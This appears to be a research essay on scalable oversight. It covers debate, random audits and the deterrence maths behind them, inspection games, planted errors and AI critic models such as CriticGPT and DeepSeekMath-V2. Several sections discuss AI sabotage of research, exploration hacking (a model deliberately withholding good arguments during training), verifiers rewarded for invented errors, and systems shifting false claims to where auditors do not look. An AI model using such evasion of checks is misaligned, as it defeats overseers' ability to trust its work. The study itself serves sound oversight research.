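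Naming a crux narrows a dispute to one claim, as recursion did in the 2019 debates between people. But here the judge rarely had to rule on that claim, because the experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted 605 of their 607 agreed answers. Almost all of its errors were therefore "agreement traps", Jiang and colleagues' term for cases in which the expert with the right answer gave it up. The method improved accuracy mainly by moving the decision from a weak judge to two stronger models. Its benefits also shrank with better judges. For one pair of experts, it beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost by about 3 points with stronger ones.

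The filter leaves out errors that both experts share, which are the ones debate is least able to catch. Suppose two experts answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 500, only one is right on 300, and both choose the same wrong answer on the other 200. If disagreement resolution settles 62% of the 300 disputes correctly, it adds 186 right answers, and a judge who accepts whatever the experts agree on scores 68.6% overall. Even a perfect method of settling disputes would reach only 80%, because nobody disputes the 200 shared errors. Elasky and colleagues' design keeps such cases, and wrong answers that the critic endorsed made up 7% to 20% of all answers.

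Applying the filter also requires knowing the correct answers. In real use, a judge would see disputes in which both experts were wrong and wouldn't know which ones those were.

### People who already know the model's answer

Recchia and colleagues studied human judges who knew the model's answer and knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They first reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people using a chat model did better than either the people or the model alone. In both the original data and a replication, participants who exchanged more than one turn with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly.

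People may therefore have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That would raise accuracy without anyone detecting a fault in the model's reasoning, and the benefit would shrink as models learned what people know. The pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. This explanation also doesn't account for why participants did better on questions about long passages.

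The first of the two experiments had 192 participants. Each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They could talk to GPT-3.5, whose original answers were right on three of the four. Half the participants first read model-written arguments for both options.

Accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but remained below the model's 75%. Participants who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much accuracy improved. When the model was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance.

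Caution may account for part of that benefit. On average, talking with the model multiplied the odds that participants gave its answer by about five if they hadn't read the arguments and by about three if they had. The experiment found no evidence that the arguments helped people tell good answers from bad ones when deciding how far to move toward the model's answer. It also showed no clear loss of accuracy when the model was right, so the results don't settle whether the arguments revealed faults or just weakened people's trust in the model.

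The conversations contain some evidence that participants found faults. In 72 of them, the participant reached the right answer although GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had drawn out contradictions or combined useful information from several questions. In another 20, GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions is unlikely to work against a model that is wrong but consistent.

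In the second experiment, people could check claims against outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of them also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4.

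The lists did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. Among the 67 people in the first wave, participants with the lists were slightly less accurate, at 72% against 74%. This difference disappeared in the second wave, which had 39 people and a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

Whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that at least one question on the list could have led a non-expert towards the truth. But they said this of only about 40% of all the questions on the lists. In one example, participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. Looking up the two verbs, the only words that differed, was sensibly marked as a high priority. But the list also included checking the phrase for "At the funeral, I", which couldn't help participants choose because it was the same in both translations.

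Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they did their research, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true in the second wave, despite the bonuses. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that the model's answers did harm, but their results give no sign that the answers helped.

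Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that participants became surer of the final answer whenever they found support for any claim in it. Some increase in confidence can be reasonable. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right and makes ten claims. If the answer is wrong, exactly one of the claims is false. Confirming three claims chosen at random raises the chance that the answer is right to 81%. But if the researcher checks only claims that are easy to look up, and the false one is never among them, confirming three should leave the chance at 75%.

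## Random checks, penalties and the checker's motive to look

A researcher who looks up only easy claims may never reach the false one. Drawing claims at random avoids this, because a tedious claim is then as likely to come up as any other. A random draw also doesn't depend on an opponent, so it can find errors that both debaters share, but it often misses rare errors.

### What a random sample can catch

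Suppose a report makes 200 claims and an auditor checks 20 of them at random. If 4 of the 200 are false, the chance that all 4 are among the 180 the auditor skips is

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) ≈ 0.65.

If 4 of 200 claims are false and an auditor checks 20 at random, the auditor has about a 35% chance of catching at least one false claim. If only one claim is false, the chance is 10%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check 105 claims when 4 are false and 190 when only one is.

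If 1% of the claims in a very large collection are false, the chance that n random checks all find nothing is 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% when n is 299. An auditor who checks 299 claims and finds no error can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are false. This means that a clean result would have been unlikely if 1% or more were false. The probability that fewer than 1% are false is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how good the collection was likely to be before the audit. To allow for one error in the sample, the auditor needs 473 checks. If the auditor recognises only 60% of the false claims checked, a clean sample has to contain 498 claims instead of 299.

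### Weighting the draw by risk or by cost

Auditors who know where errors tend to occur can catch more of them than a uniform random draw would, at least until the system learns where they look. Suppose 40 of the 200 claims are risky, perhaps because they involve calculations, and the other 160 are routine. The table shows the chance that 20 checks catch at least one of 4 false claims.

| Checks on risky claims / routine claims | 3 false claims are risky, 1 is routine | All 4 false claims are routine |
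|---|---|---|
| 20 / 0 | 88% | 0% |
| 15 / 5 | 77% | 12% |
| 4 / 16 | 35% | 35% |

In the last row, both groups are checked at the same rate, so it makes no difference where the false claims are. The first row works best against honest mistakes but worst against a system that can move its false claims to where nobody checks. Splitting the checks 15 to 5 keeps most of the benefit against honest mistakes, but protects only weakly against a system that adapts.

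The cost of a check matters too. An auditor with limited time might rank claims by

(chance that the claim is false × loss if it is false) / cost of checking it.

Suppose a claim has a 2% chance of being false, we would lose 10 hours' work if it were, and checking it takes six minutes. Checking it saves two hours on average for each hour spent. Another claim has a 10% chance of being false and would lose us 100 hours, but it takes 10 hours to check, so checking it saves only one hour per hour spent. An auditor is right to check the easy claim first, although the expected loss from the difficult one is 50 times as large. But if the auditor always runs out of time before reaching the difficult claims, the system can make errors in them without being caught.

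### How much checking deters a false claim

An audit can also discourage false claims that it never examines. Suppose a false claim gains the system g if nobody catches it and costs it F if somebody does. In training, both would be amounts of reward. If the auditor checks a share a of all claims and never misjudges one, a false claim earns (1 − a) × g − a × F on average. It stops being profitable once

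a ≥ g / (g + F).

If F is 9g, the auditor has to check 10% of the claims, as the auditor with 20 checks and 200 claims does. That audit would miss a single false claim nine times out of ten, but it can still remove the incentive to make the claim.

Imperfect checks raise the required rate. If a check recognises a false claim with probability d, the rate becomes g / (d × (g + F)). With F still at 9g, it rises from 10% to about 17% when d is 60%, and to 100% when d is 10%. If d is lower still, even checking every claim won't deter the system unless the penalty increases. False alarms make things worse because they also penalise honest claims. If a check wrongly condemns a true claim with probability e, the rate is

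g / (d × g + (d − e) × F),

which comes to about 20% with d at 60% and e at 10%.

The formula is another reason to check some claims more often than others. If a false claim would gain the system as much as the penalty would take away, the auditor has to check half of all such claims. Larger penalties allow fewer checks, but they make each false alarm hurt an honest system more, and it may respond by leaving out true claims it isn't sure about. Penalties also don't deter false claims that the system believes.

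### Choosing between two facts

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein worked out when a judge should choose at random. A speaker who knows two facts wants the judge to accept a request, whether or not the facts justify it. The judge can check only one of the facts. Before the speaker says anything, the judge settles on a rule for what to check and when to accept. The speaker then says whatever is most likely to get the request accepted. The best rule is the one that leads to the fewest wrong decisions.

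In the bridge example, the AI system is the speaker and the judge is the listener. If the bridge is safe when either of its two supports is sound, the judge should ask the system to name a sound support and then inspect it. This judge will never be wrong, whereas a judge who picked a support at random would sometimes reject a safe bridge.

The system's choice is useless if both the bearing and the pier have to be sound, because the system will always point to the sound one. Suppose the bearing alone is faulty in 20% of cases and the pier alone in 5%. A judge who always inspects the bearing is wrong 5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a judge who picks one of the two at random with equal probability.

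Random choice is best when the two facts have to match. Suppose the bearing and the seat it rests on each come in small, medium and large, and the bridge is safe only if they are the same size. They match 60% of the time. The three sizes are equally common, and the six possible mismatches are equally likely. The system's answer is "both small", "both medium" or "both large", and the judge has time to measure one part.

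- If the judge always measures the bearing, the system always names the bearing's true size. The judge catches no mismatches and is wrong 40% of the time.
- The judge can let the choice depend on what the system says, for example by measuring the bearing after "both small" and the seat otherwise. This catches two of the six mismatches, those with a small seat and a larger bearing. The judge is wrong about 27% of the time, which is the best that any rule without randomness can do.
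- If the judge tosses a coin, the system can name the true size of one part, but half the time the judge measures the other. The judge is wrong 20% of the time.

No rule can improve on 20%. Three cases show why: a matching pair, a mismatch with the same bearing size and a mismatch with the same seat size. Any statement that gets the matching pair accepted after the bearing is measured would also get the first mismatch accepted. The same is true of the seat and the second mismatch. The judge's chances of being wrong in the three cases must therefore add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle, because the cases form an L on a grid of possible facts. Without randomness, the judge is always wrong in at least one case of every such trio. With a coin toss, the judge is wrong half the time in each mismatch and never in the matching pair, which produces fewer errors over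 all the trios.

### Accepting a claim only on passed checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) bases acceptance of a claim solely on random checks. A person may question a language model about its claim for a limited number of rounds, but the model's explanations don't count as evidence, however convincing they are. Evidence is a number that starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q, where q is the highest chance that a false claim could pass that check, including the chance that the person makes a mistake. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if it fails a check or the rounds run out. Under this rule, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the model replies.

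Their main example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser writes a complete list of requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random and compares the relevant schedule entries with the original records. With 100 requirements and an organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly, q is 1 − 0.9/100, or 0.991. For δ to be 5%, the evidence has to reach 20, which takes 332 passed checks. If the organiser has time for only 20 checks, the evidence reaches 1.2 when the schedule passes them all.

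Those 332 draws would check many requirements several times. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and, on the same assumptions, would let a faulty schedule through at most 1% of the time. Random draws are useful when the auditor can't cover the whole list, but in that case they can't provide strong evidence against a single error.

More checks also give a sound schedule more chances to fail. Even if the organiser were right 99% of the time and the model always supplied the correct records, reaching the threshold would take 302 checks. A sound schedule would then be guaranteed only about a 5% chance of passing them all. Its actual chance could be much higher, because a botched check may still result in a pass.

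Random checks work much better when a single error affects many of the possible checks. To test whether a large table of numbers is the product of two others, a person can multiply all three by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, even if only one entry is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a person who runs five such tests has at most a 3.3% chance of accepting a wrong product and at least a 91% chance of accepting a correct one. Doing the entire multiplication once by hand limits the chance of accepting a wrong product only to 6.2%, because a single slip can ruin the result. These figures rest on assumptions about how reliably people do the arithmetic, and nobody has yet tested the method with human reviewers.

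Reviewers can still follow up on anything suspicious. In each round, they make a random draw with a fixed probability and otherwise ask a question of their own. If that probability is one half, the number of passes for the schedule doubles to about 665, because the calculation counts only the random draws.

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model questioned another and accepted or rejected its answer without any prescribed checks. On 513 very difficult multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 32% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers unchanged and 25% of its right ones. In another pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 37% of GPT-5.5's wrong first answers and 73% of its right ones. A model's approval after a conversation can therefore be good evidence that an answer is right or no evidence at all, and a user can't tell which without the correct answers.

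### Why checkers stop looking

The deterrence calculation assumed that the auditor keeps checking. Game theorists have questioned this assumption since the 1960s, when they began to study inspection games, at first to plan inspections under arms control treaties. Suppose a check costs the checker c, and an undetected false claim costs the checker L. If a share q of claims is false, checking is worthwhile only if q × L is greater than c. Once the threat of an audit has made false claims rare enough, the checker does better not to check, and false claims become profitable again.

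In the only stable outcome, the checker examines a share g/(g + F) of claims, and a share c/L of all claims is false. If a check takes half an hour and a missed error loses the checker 50 hours, 1% of claims are false. A higher penalty does not change that percentage, because the checker responds by checking less. Raising F from 9g to 19g lowers the share of claims checked from 10% to 5%. Faster checks do reduce false claims, to 0.2% if a check takes six minutes.

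An organisation can avoid this result by committing to a fixed audit rate, for instance by having a computer pick 10% of the claims at random and paying people to check them. But these people may sign off claims without reading them, which saves them half an hour each time and rarely has consequences if errors are rare.

In outsourced computation, researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues described it in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015), a study of cryptocurrency networks such as Ethereum. Participants are supposed to recheck one another's computations, but they earn money by being first to add new records. Rechecking a long computation puts them behind, so each does better by skipping it and relying on the others. If they all do this, a wrong result can enter the record.

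An AI opponent or critic with limited computing time may face the same choice. If only one claim in a thousand is false and searching for errors takes time it could use to improve its other arguments, training it to win would probably teach it to search less. As the system it opposes became more honest, its failure to object would then become weaker evidence that a claim is true.

### Planting errors to restore the motive

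One solution is to plant errors so that checkers always have something to find. In TrueBit, a system for outsourced computation that Teutsch and Reitwießner proposed in 2017, the party doing the work must occasionally submit a wrong answer on purpose, and checkers who catch it share a jackpot. Similarly, airport screening software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags.

Suppose a checker earns a bonus B for each error found, and catches a false claim with probability d when looking. If q is the share of claims with real errors and p the share with planted errors, looking pays as long as

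(q + p) × d × B > c.

If a check takes half an hour, finding an error earns a bonus of 10 hours' pay and the checker never misses one, checking is worth the checker's time only when at least 5% of claims are false. If only 0.1% are false, a check earns about 36 seconds' pay on average. Planting errors in another 5% of claims makes checking worthwhile again. With a bonus of 50 hours' pay, planting errors in about 1% would be enough. In both cases the organisation pays about half an hour's wages for each claim checked, so planting errors doesn't make checking cheaper, but it does make it possible to pay for careful work when nobody can observe the care directly.

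Planted errors work only if checkers can't tell them from real ones. Otherwise, checkers will learn to look for the planted kind, and an AI checker trained on many of them may learn this especially well. The planted errors have to appear among the tedious claims as well as the easy ones. The bonus has to come with a deduction for false alarms, or checkers will gain by objecting to everything. The organisation has to keep a reliable list of the errors it planted so that none survives in the final report. Even a well-run scheme mostly rewards checkers for finding errors that somebody could think of planting.

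### Keeping errors rare on average

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on training to keep errors rare. It considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. The system might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. Debate covers every answer and action, and the company regularly retrains the models on the outcomes. If several other conditions hold, this keeps the share of errors below some limit, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right.

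The sketch therefore applies only where a few errors can't cause serious harm. Suppose the system takes 2,000 actions in a run, one in a thousand is bad on average, and sabotage takes at least ten bad actions. A run then has two bad actions on average. If they occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 20,000. But a limit on the average also allows bad actions to cluster. If one run in five contained ten and the others none, the average would be the same and 20% of the runs would be sabotaged. The sketch allows for this by assuming the worst about every error that remains. It also proposes resetting the data centre after each run so that the system can't spread sabotage over several runs.

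The research paper from each run gets a stricter test. The company trains a version of the model as a checker, runs several debates about the paper and uses it only if it passes them all. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each of five independent debates, it would pass all five about 0.03% of the time. If every debate missed the same flaws, the figure would stay at 20%. A sound paper with a 95% chance of passing each independent debate would pass all five only 77% of the time.

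Debaters also need a motive to look, and the sketch identifies a threat that bonuses may not remove, called exploration hacking. A model might deliberately avoid trying certain good counterarguments during training so that training never reinforces them. One proposed test is to train the opponent further while leaving the first debater unchanged. If the first debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that this debater hadn't been holding back. The sketch describes such tests as early ideas and the lack of reliable evidence against exploration hacking as a major gap.

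### 722 mathematical manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, which form 372 families of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results come with computer-checkable proofs in Lean. OpenAI said that some of the others could contain errors. In August it had released only ten results from another model, and Quartz (2026) reported that all ten had complete Lean proofs.

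Checking a finished Lean proof takes almost no effort, while checking a proof in ordinary mathematical prose can take a specialist a long time. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that a Lean proof gives confidence only if the statement at the top correctly expresses the original problem, so a person still has to read that statement. Lean also can't show that a result is new or important.

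The results without Lean proofs seem likely to be mostly the ones that were harder to formalise, because formal proofs depend on how much of the surrounding mathematics already exists in Lean. If so, the split between formal and informal proofs in effect selects results by how easy they are to check, but OpenAI may have had other reasons for it. Either way, the results with formal proofs are not a random sample of the collection, so they provide little evidence about the other 58%.

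The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts.

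The sign error suggests another way to weight the checks. Reviewers could start with the results that support the most others, because a mistake in a manuscript that two others depend on affects all three.

A random sample would be more informative about the rest. If each family has one main result, about 216 results lack a Lean proof. If specialists drew 20 of these at random and found all 20 correct, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 29 of the 216 were wrong. That would be weak assurance for a lot of work, but it would apply to the manuscripts that nobody had read.

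In practice, mathematicians choose what to read by their own interests. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Mathematicians may also have little motive to read on. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. That would have spared readers much of the checking at the start, but left the same difficult proofs to check later.

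## What critics are rewarded for finding, and who checks the critics

A critic model can read all 722 manuscripts, but its training determines which faults it reports. Usually, the critic writes several critiques of the same answer, and people, or a model that imitates them, score each one. Training then makes critiques like the high-scoring ones more likely. The critic therefore learns to report the faults its raters reward, which may not be the ones that matter most to whoever relies on the answer.

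### How the reward decides what a critic reports

Suppose a critic gains a for every objection that the raters accept and loses F for every objection they reject. If the raters never make mistakes, and a suspected fault is real with probability p, reporting it pays when

p > F / (a + F).

In this example, a critic has 60 suspicions about a draft with 16 faults. Ten are 80% likely to be right, ten are 40% likely and forty are 10% likely. On average, 8, 4 and 4 of the suspicions in these groups are correct, which accounts for all 16 faults. The table shows how the penalty changes the critic's report.

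| Penalty for a false alarm | Lowest probability worth reporting | Objections raised | Real faults reported | Real faults left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60 | 16 | 0 |
| Half the reward | 33% | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Equal to the reward | 50% | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Nine times the reward | 90% | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Without a penalty, the critic buries the 16 faults among 44 false alarms. With a very large one, it reports nothing.

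Giving a critic the same reward for every accepted fault encourages it to look for minor ones. If finding one broken inference takes as much computing as finding six formatting slips, the critic scores higher by looking for formatting slips.

Raters' mistakes also affect which faults the critic learns to report. Suppose raters recognise a certain kind of subtle fault only 40% of the time, even after the critic has pointed it out. If the penalty equals the reward, the critic loses 0.2a on average by reporting such a fault, even when it is certain to be real. Training will then discourage the critic from reporting faults that are hard to explain, much as it discourages a debater from raising objections that the judge won't believe.

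Raters can discourage silence by deducting m points for every fault the critic misses. Reporting a suspected fault then has a higher expected score than staying silent when p, the probability that the fault is real, exceeds F / (a + m + F), where a is the reward for reporting a real fault and F is the penalty for reporting a false one. If F equals a and m is twice as large, the deduction lowers the threshold from 50% to 25%. But raters can deduct points only for faults they know about, which is a reason to plant some faults in the work the critic reviews.

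### Early critics for summaries and code

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022), mentioned earlier, found that critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. People reported more flaws at every level of severity, but the largest increase was in minor ones. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. They also rated the summaries lower when they had help.

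OpenAI applied the idea to computer code with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes its training. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then compared several critiques of the altered program, rating whether each critique caught the planted bug, missed any serious problem, or contained invented bugs or nitpicks. They also gave each critique an overall rating. A second model learned to predict the overall rating, and its predictions were used as the reward for training the critic.

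The planted bugs let raters notice what a critique had left out. Without a known bug to look for, raters agreed less often about which critique was better, and critics trained on those comparisons performed worse. To keep the bugs hard to find, the team asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

Contractors preferred model-written critiques to those by other contractors more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with natural bugs. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot. Someone had already noticed every natural bug in the test, so neither set measures how often a critic finds a natural bug that nobody has noticed. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", but without a complete list of the errors in that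 data, nobody can say what share it found.

McAleese and colleagues could also adjust the critic's thoroughness after training. For each program, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + L × number of passages criticised.

Raising L produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but are more likely to contain invented bugs and nitpicks. L works like the penalty in the table above, except that users can choose a different balance for each task without retraining the critic.

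Incomplete critiques can do further damage when developers use them as training data. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, asked trained experts to criticise AI-written descriptions of videos, then trained models on the criticisms and the corrected descriptions. The models' performance depended on whether the criticisms were accurate, complete and specific about how to fix the fault.

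### Critiques of critiques

In the reward modelling that Leike and colleagues proposed, a model learns from a user's feedback what the user wants, and another system is trained to score well on that model. Recursive reward modelling builds on this by using AI helpers to evaluate more capable systems. The 2022 critic was a small step towards the recursive version, because it had learned from people in the same pool as those it later assisted.

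A person may also struggle to judge the helper's criticisms. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one. Two people answered a multiple-choice question and explained their reasoning. At the first level of critique, other people read both answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the second level, a person read the answers and two first-level critiques before answering. At the third level, a person also read two second-level critiques.

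When people filled every role, accuracy on 64 school mathematics questions rose from 66% for the original answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at successive levels of critique. People at higher levels also had more of others' work to read. A majority vote among seven independent answers, which takes about as much work as one third-level critique, was right 86% of the time, about 8 points (five questions) below the third-level critiques. On an English reading test, third-level critiques scored 67% and the vote scored 57%.

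The gains were less steady when people judged the work of AI models that outperformed them on the tasks. The table gives the people's accuracy.

| Task and AI model | Without AI | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
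| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Most of the improvement came from just seeing the AI's answers. The last level lowered accuracy in three of the four cases, but by at most three questions out of about 64 per task. These results give some support to judging one level of AI critique, but very little to adding another.

Wen and colleagues also let models fill every role, with weak results. When Qwen2.5-14B had one right and one wrong answer to compare, it chose correctly about 56% of the time. It could also reject both answers and work out its own, but when both were wrong, it was right only 1.1% of the time, and 1.6% and 1.3% at the next two levels. Newer models may do better, and the same test would show whether they find faults that every earlier critique missed.

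### A second-level check in DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built a second-level check into the training of a critic for mathematical proofs, which they call a verifier. It lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 1 if the proof is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal one. At first, the reward depended on how close this score s′ was to an expert's score s:

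1 − |s′ − s|.

The verifier could therefore earn the full reward for rejecting a flawed proof even if it had made up the error it cited. To prevent this, the team used experts' ratings of the verifier's reports to train a "meta-verifier", which checks whether the problems listed in a report exist and whether they justify the score. The team multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score based on an invented error could earn nothing.

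With this change, the average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier supplied both these ratings and part of the reward, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly. Even at face value, the rise shows only that the verifier gave better reasons for its proof scores, which were as accurate as before.

Training penalises a verifier for passing a flawed proof, because its score is then higher than the expert's. But if a proof contains two fatal errors, finding one is enough to justify a score of 0. The verifier gets no extra reward for finding the other, as Shao and colleagues describe the rewards.

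In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the experts' scores for new proofs. The verifier examined each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked only the reports that listed problems. If no report identified a genuine problem, the proof received a score of 1. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks. But if every report misses a fault, the flawed proof is labelled sound in the training data, and the next verifier loses reward for reporting the fault.

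To catch missed faults, the team had the verifier examine each proof 64 times in its most thorough searches. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of noticing a fault, all 64 would miss it about 0.1% of the time. With a 1% chance, they would miss it 53% of the time, and if the attempts all tended to miss the same faults, repetition would not help. The proofs that passed all 64 attempts held up well when experts read them, including solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Those were school competition problems, so the result may not carry over to research mathematics.

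### Eight faults that perfect checking leaves unseen

In the earlier example, one critic loses as much for a false alarm as it gains for a real fault. It raises 10 objections to the draft, and 8 of them are valid. A perfect second-level check removes the two false ones, but the draft has 16 faults, so 8 are still undetected. A third or fourth level won't find them either if it judges only the same objections.

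A second-level check can help indirectly, by making it safe to lower the penalty. The critic can then report all 60 suspicions, and a perfect check removes the 44 false ones and keeps all 16 faults. That takes 60 checks instead of 10. If the checker wrongly passed one false objection in five, about nine would remain. Even a perfect check wouldn't reveal a fault the critic didn't suspect.

The CriticGPT experiments had a similar result when people reviewed the critic's output. Contractors who started from the critic's comments often deleted some, but less often added their own. Together, the contractors and the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. People who concentrate on the critic's comments may neglect the rest of the code.

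### False alarms and trifles in AI reviews

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examines what AI critics report in scientific peer review. For the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, which read the manuscripts, supplementary files and code.

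| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models raised more false objections than the best human reviewers, but their correct objections were more often important. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best humans in the last column was statistically significant. The instructions may have helped the models here, because they allowed at most five criticisms per paper, which encouraged the models to leave out trivial ones. Human reviewers had no limit and averaged almost nine.

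Of the scientists' 260 comments on the models' weaknesses, the largest group, 100, was about objections that were too harsh for the field or demanded work beyond the scope of the paper. The scientists also often complained that the models' reviews listed something as missing when it was in the paper. One review criticised an air pollution paper for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although an equation in the paper gave the correction.

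Users of OpenAIReview, a public tool for reviewing papers, had similar complaints. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) counted 407 votes for its comments and 283 against. They used a model to classify the negative votes and checked a sample by hand. Of the negative votes, 39% were for false alarms, 17% for trivial points and 15% for unreasonable demands for detail. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so the votes are weak evidence about the rest.

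Rewarding critics for finding important faults would be difficult because experts disagree about which faults are important. When two scientists in the *Nature* study rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was on a three-level scale.

### Faults that AI reviewers leave out

Nguyen and colleagues measured how many faults critics miss by inserting errors into scientific papers. The best combination they tested, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the inserted errors in a set of 24 papers. It found 85% of the flaws in experiments, but only 47% of local changes to formulas, such as a reversed sign. A critic that is good at judging arguments can therefore still miss the kind of error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts.

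Another system, 'coarse, filters its comments before showing them. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it found 20.7% of the inserted errors, while the same model found 31.0% when given a single prompt. Nguyen and colleagues think the filtering probably explains this, because the system favors a few important comments over a complete list. Filtering may be only part of the explanation, since on another set of papers the single prompt produced even fewer comments than 'coarse usually does.

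Inserting errors lets researchers count how many a reviewer misses, but models wrote and selected these errors and may notice them more easily than mistakes people make. Comparing AI reviews with human ones avoids this problem. In the *Nature* study, a single AI reviewer raised about 27% of the criticisms that a human reviewer had made. A second human raised 26%, so it is normal for a reviewer to miss most of another's criticisms. The three models together raised 46% of the human criticisms, and 59% of those that the scientists considered correct, significant and well supported.

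About 26% of the models' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and about 82% of these were correct. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar division of labor in reviews of machine learning papers. Human reviewers wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty and other features of a paper as a whole. AI systems wrote most of the comments on experiments, formulas and particular claims.

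The difference was greater for instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to work on a software project, for example which commands to run and which folders not to touch. Ordinary software tests can't establish whether such a rule is needed. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), people and AI reviewers both reviewed 139 proposed changes that included an AI-written instruction file. In 109 of these, a person raised at least one substantive concern that the AI reviewer had missed. This count doesn't include problems that only the AI caught, so it can't establish whether people or AI were better reviewers overall.

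Formatting and structure took up 19.0% of the AI reviewers' comments but 2.8% of the human reviewers' comments. The human reviewers more often questioned whether a statement was accurate (7.8% against 2.5%) or whether a rule should exist (3.9% against 0.2%).

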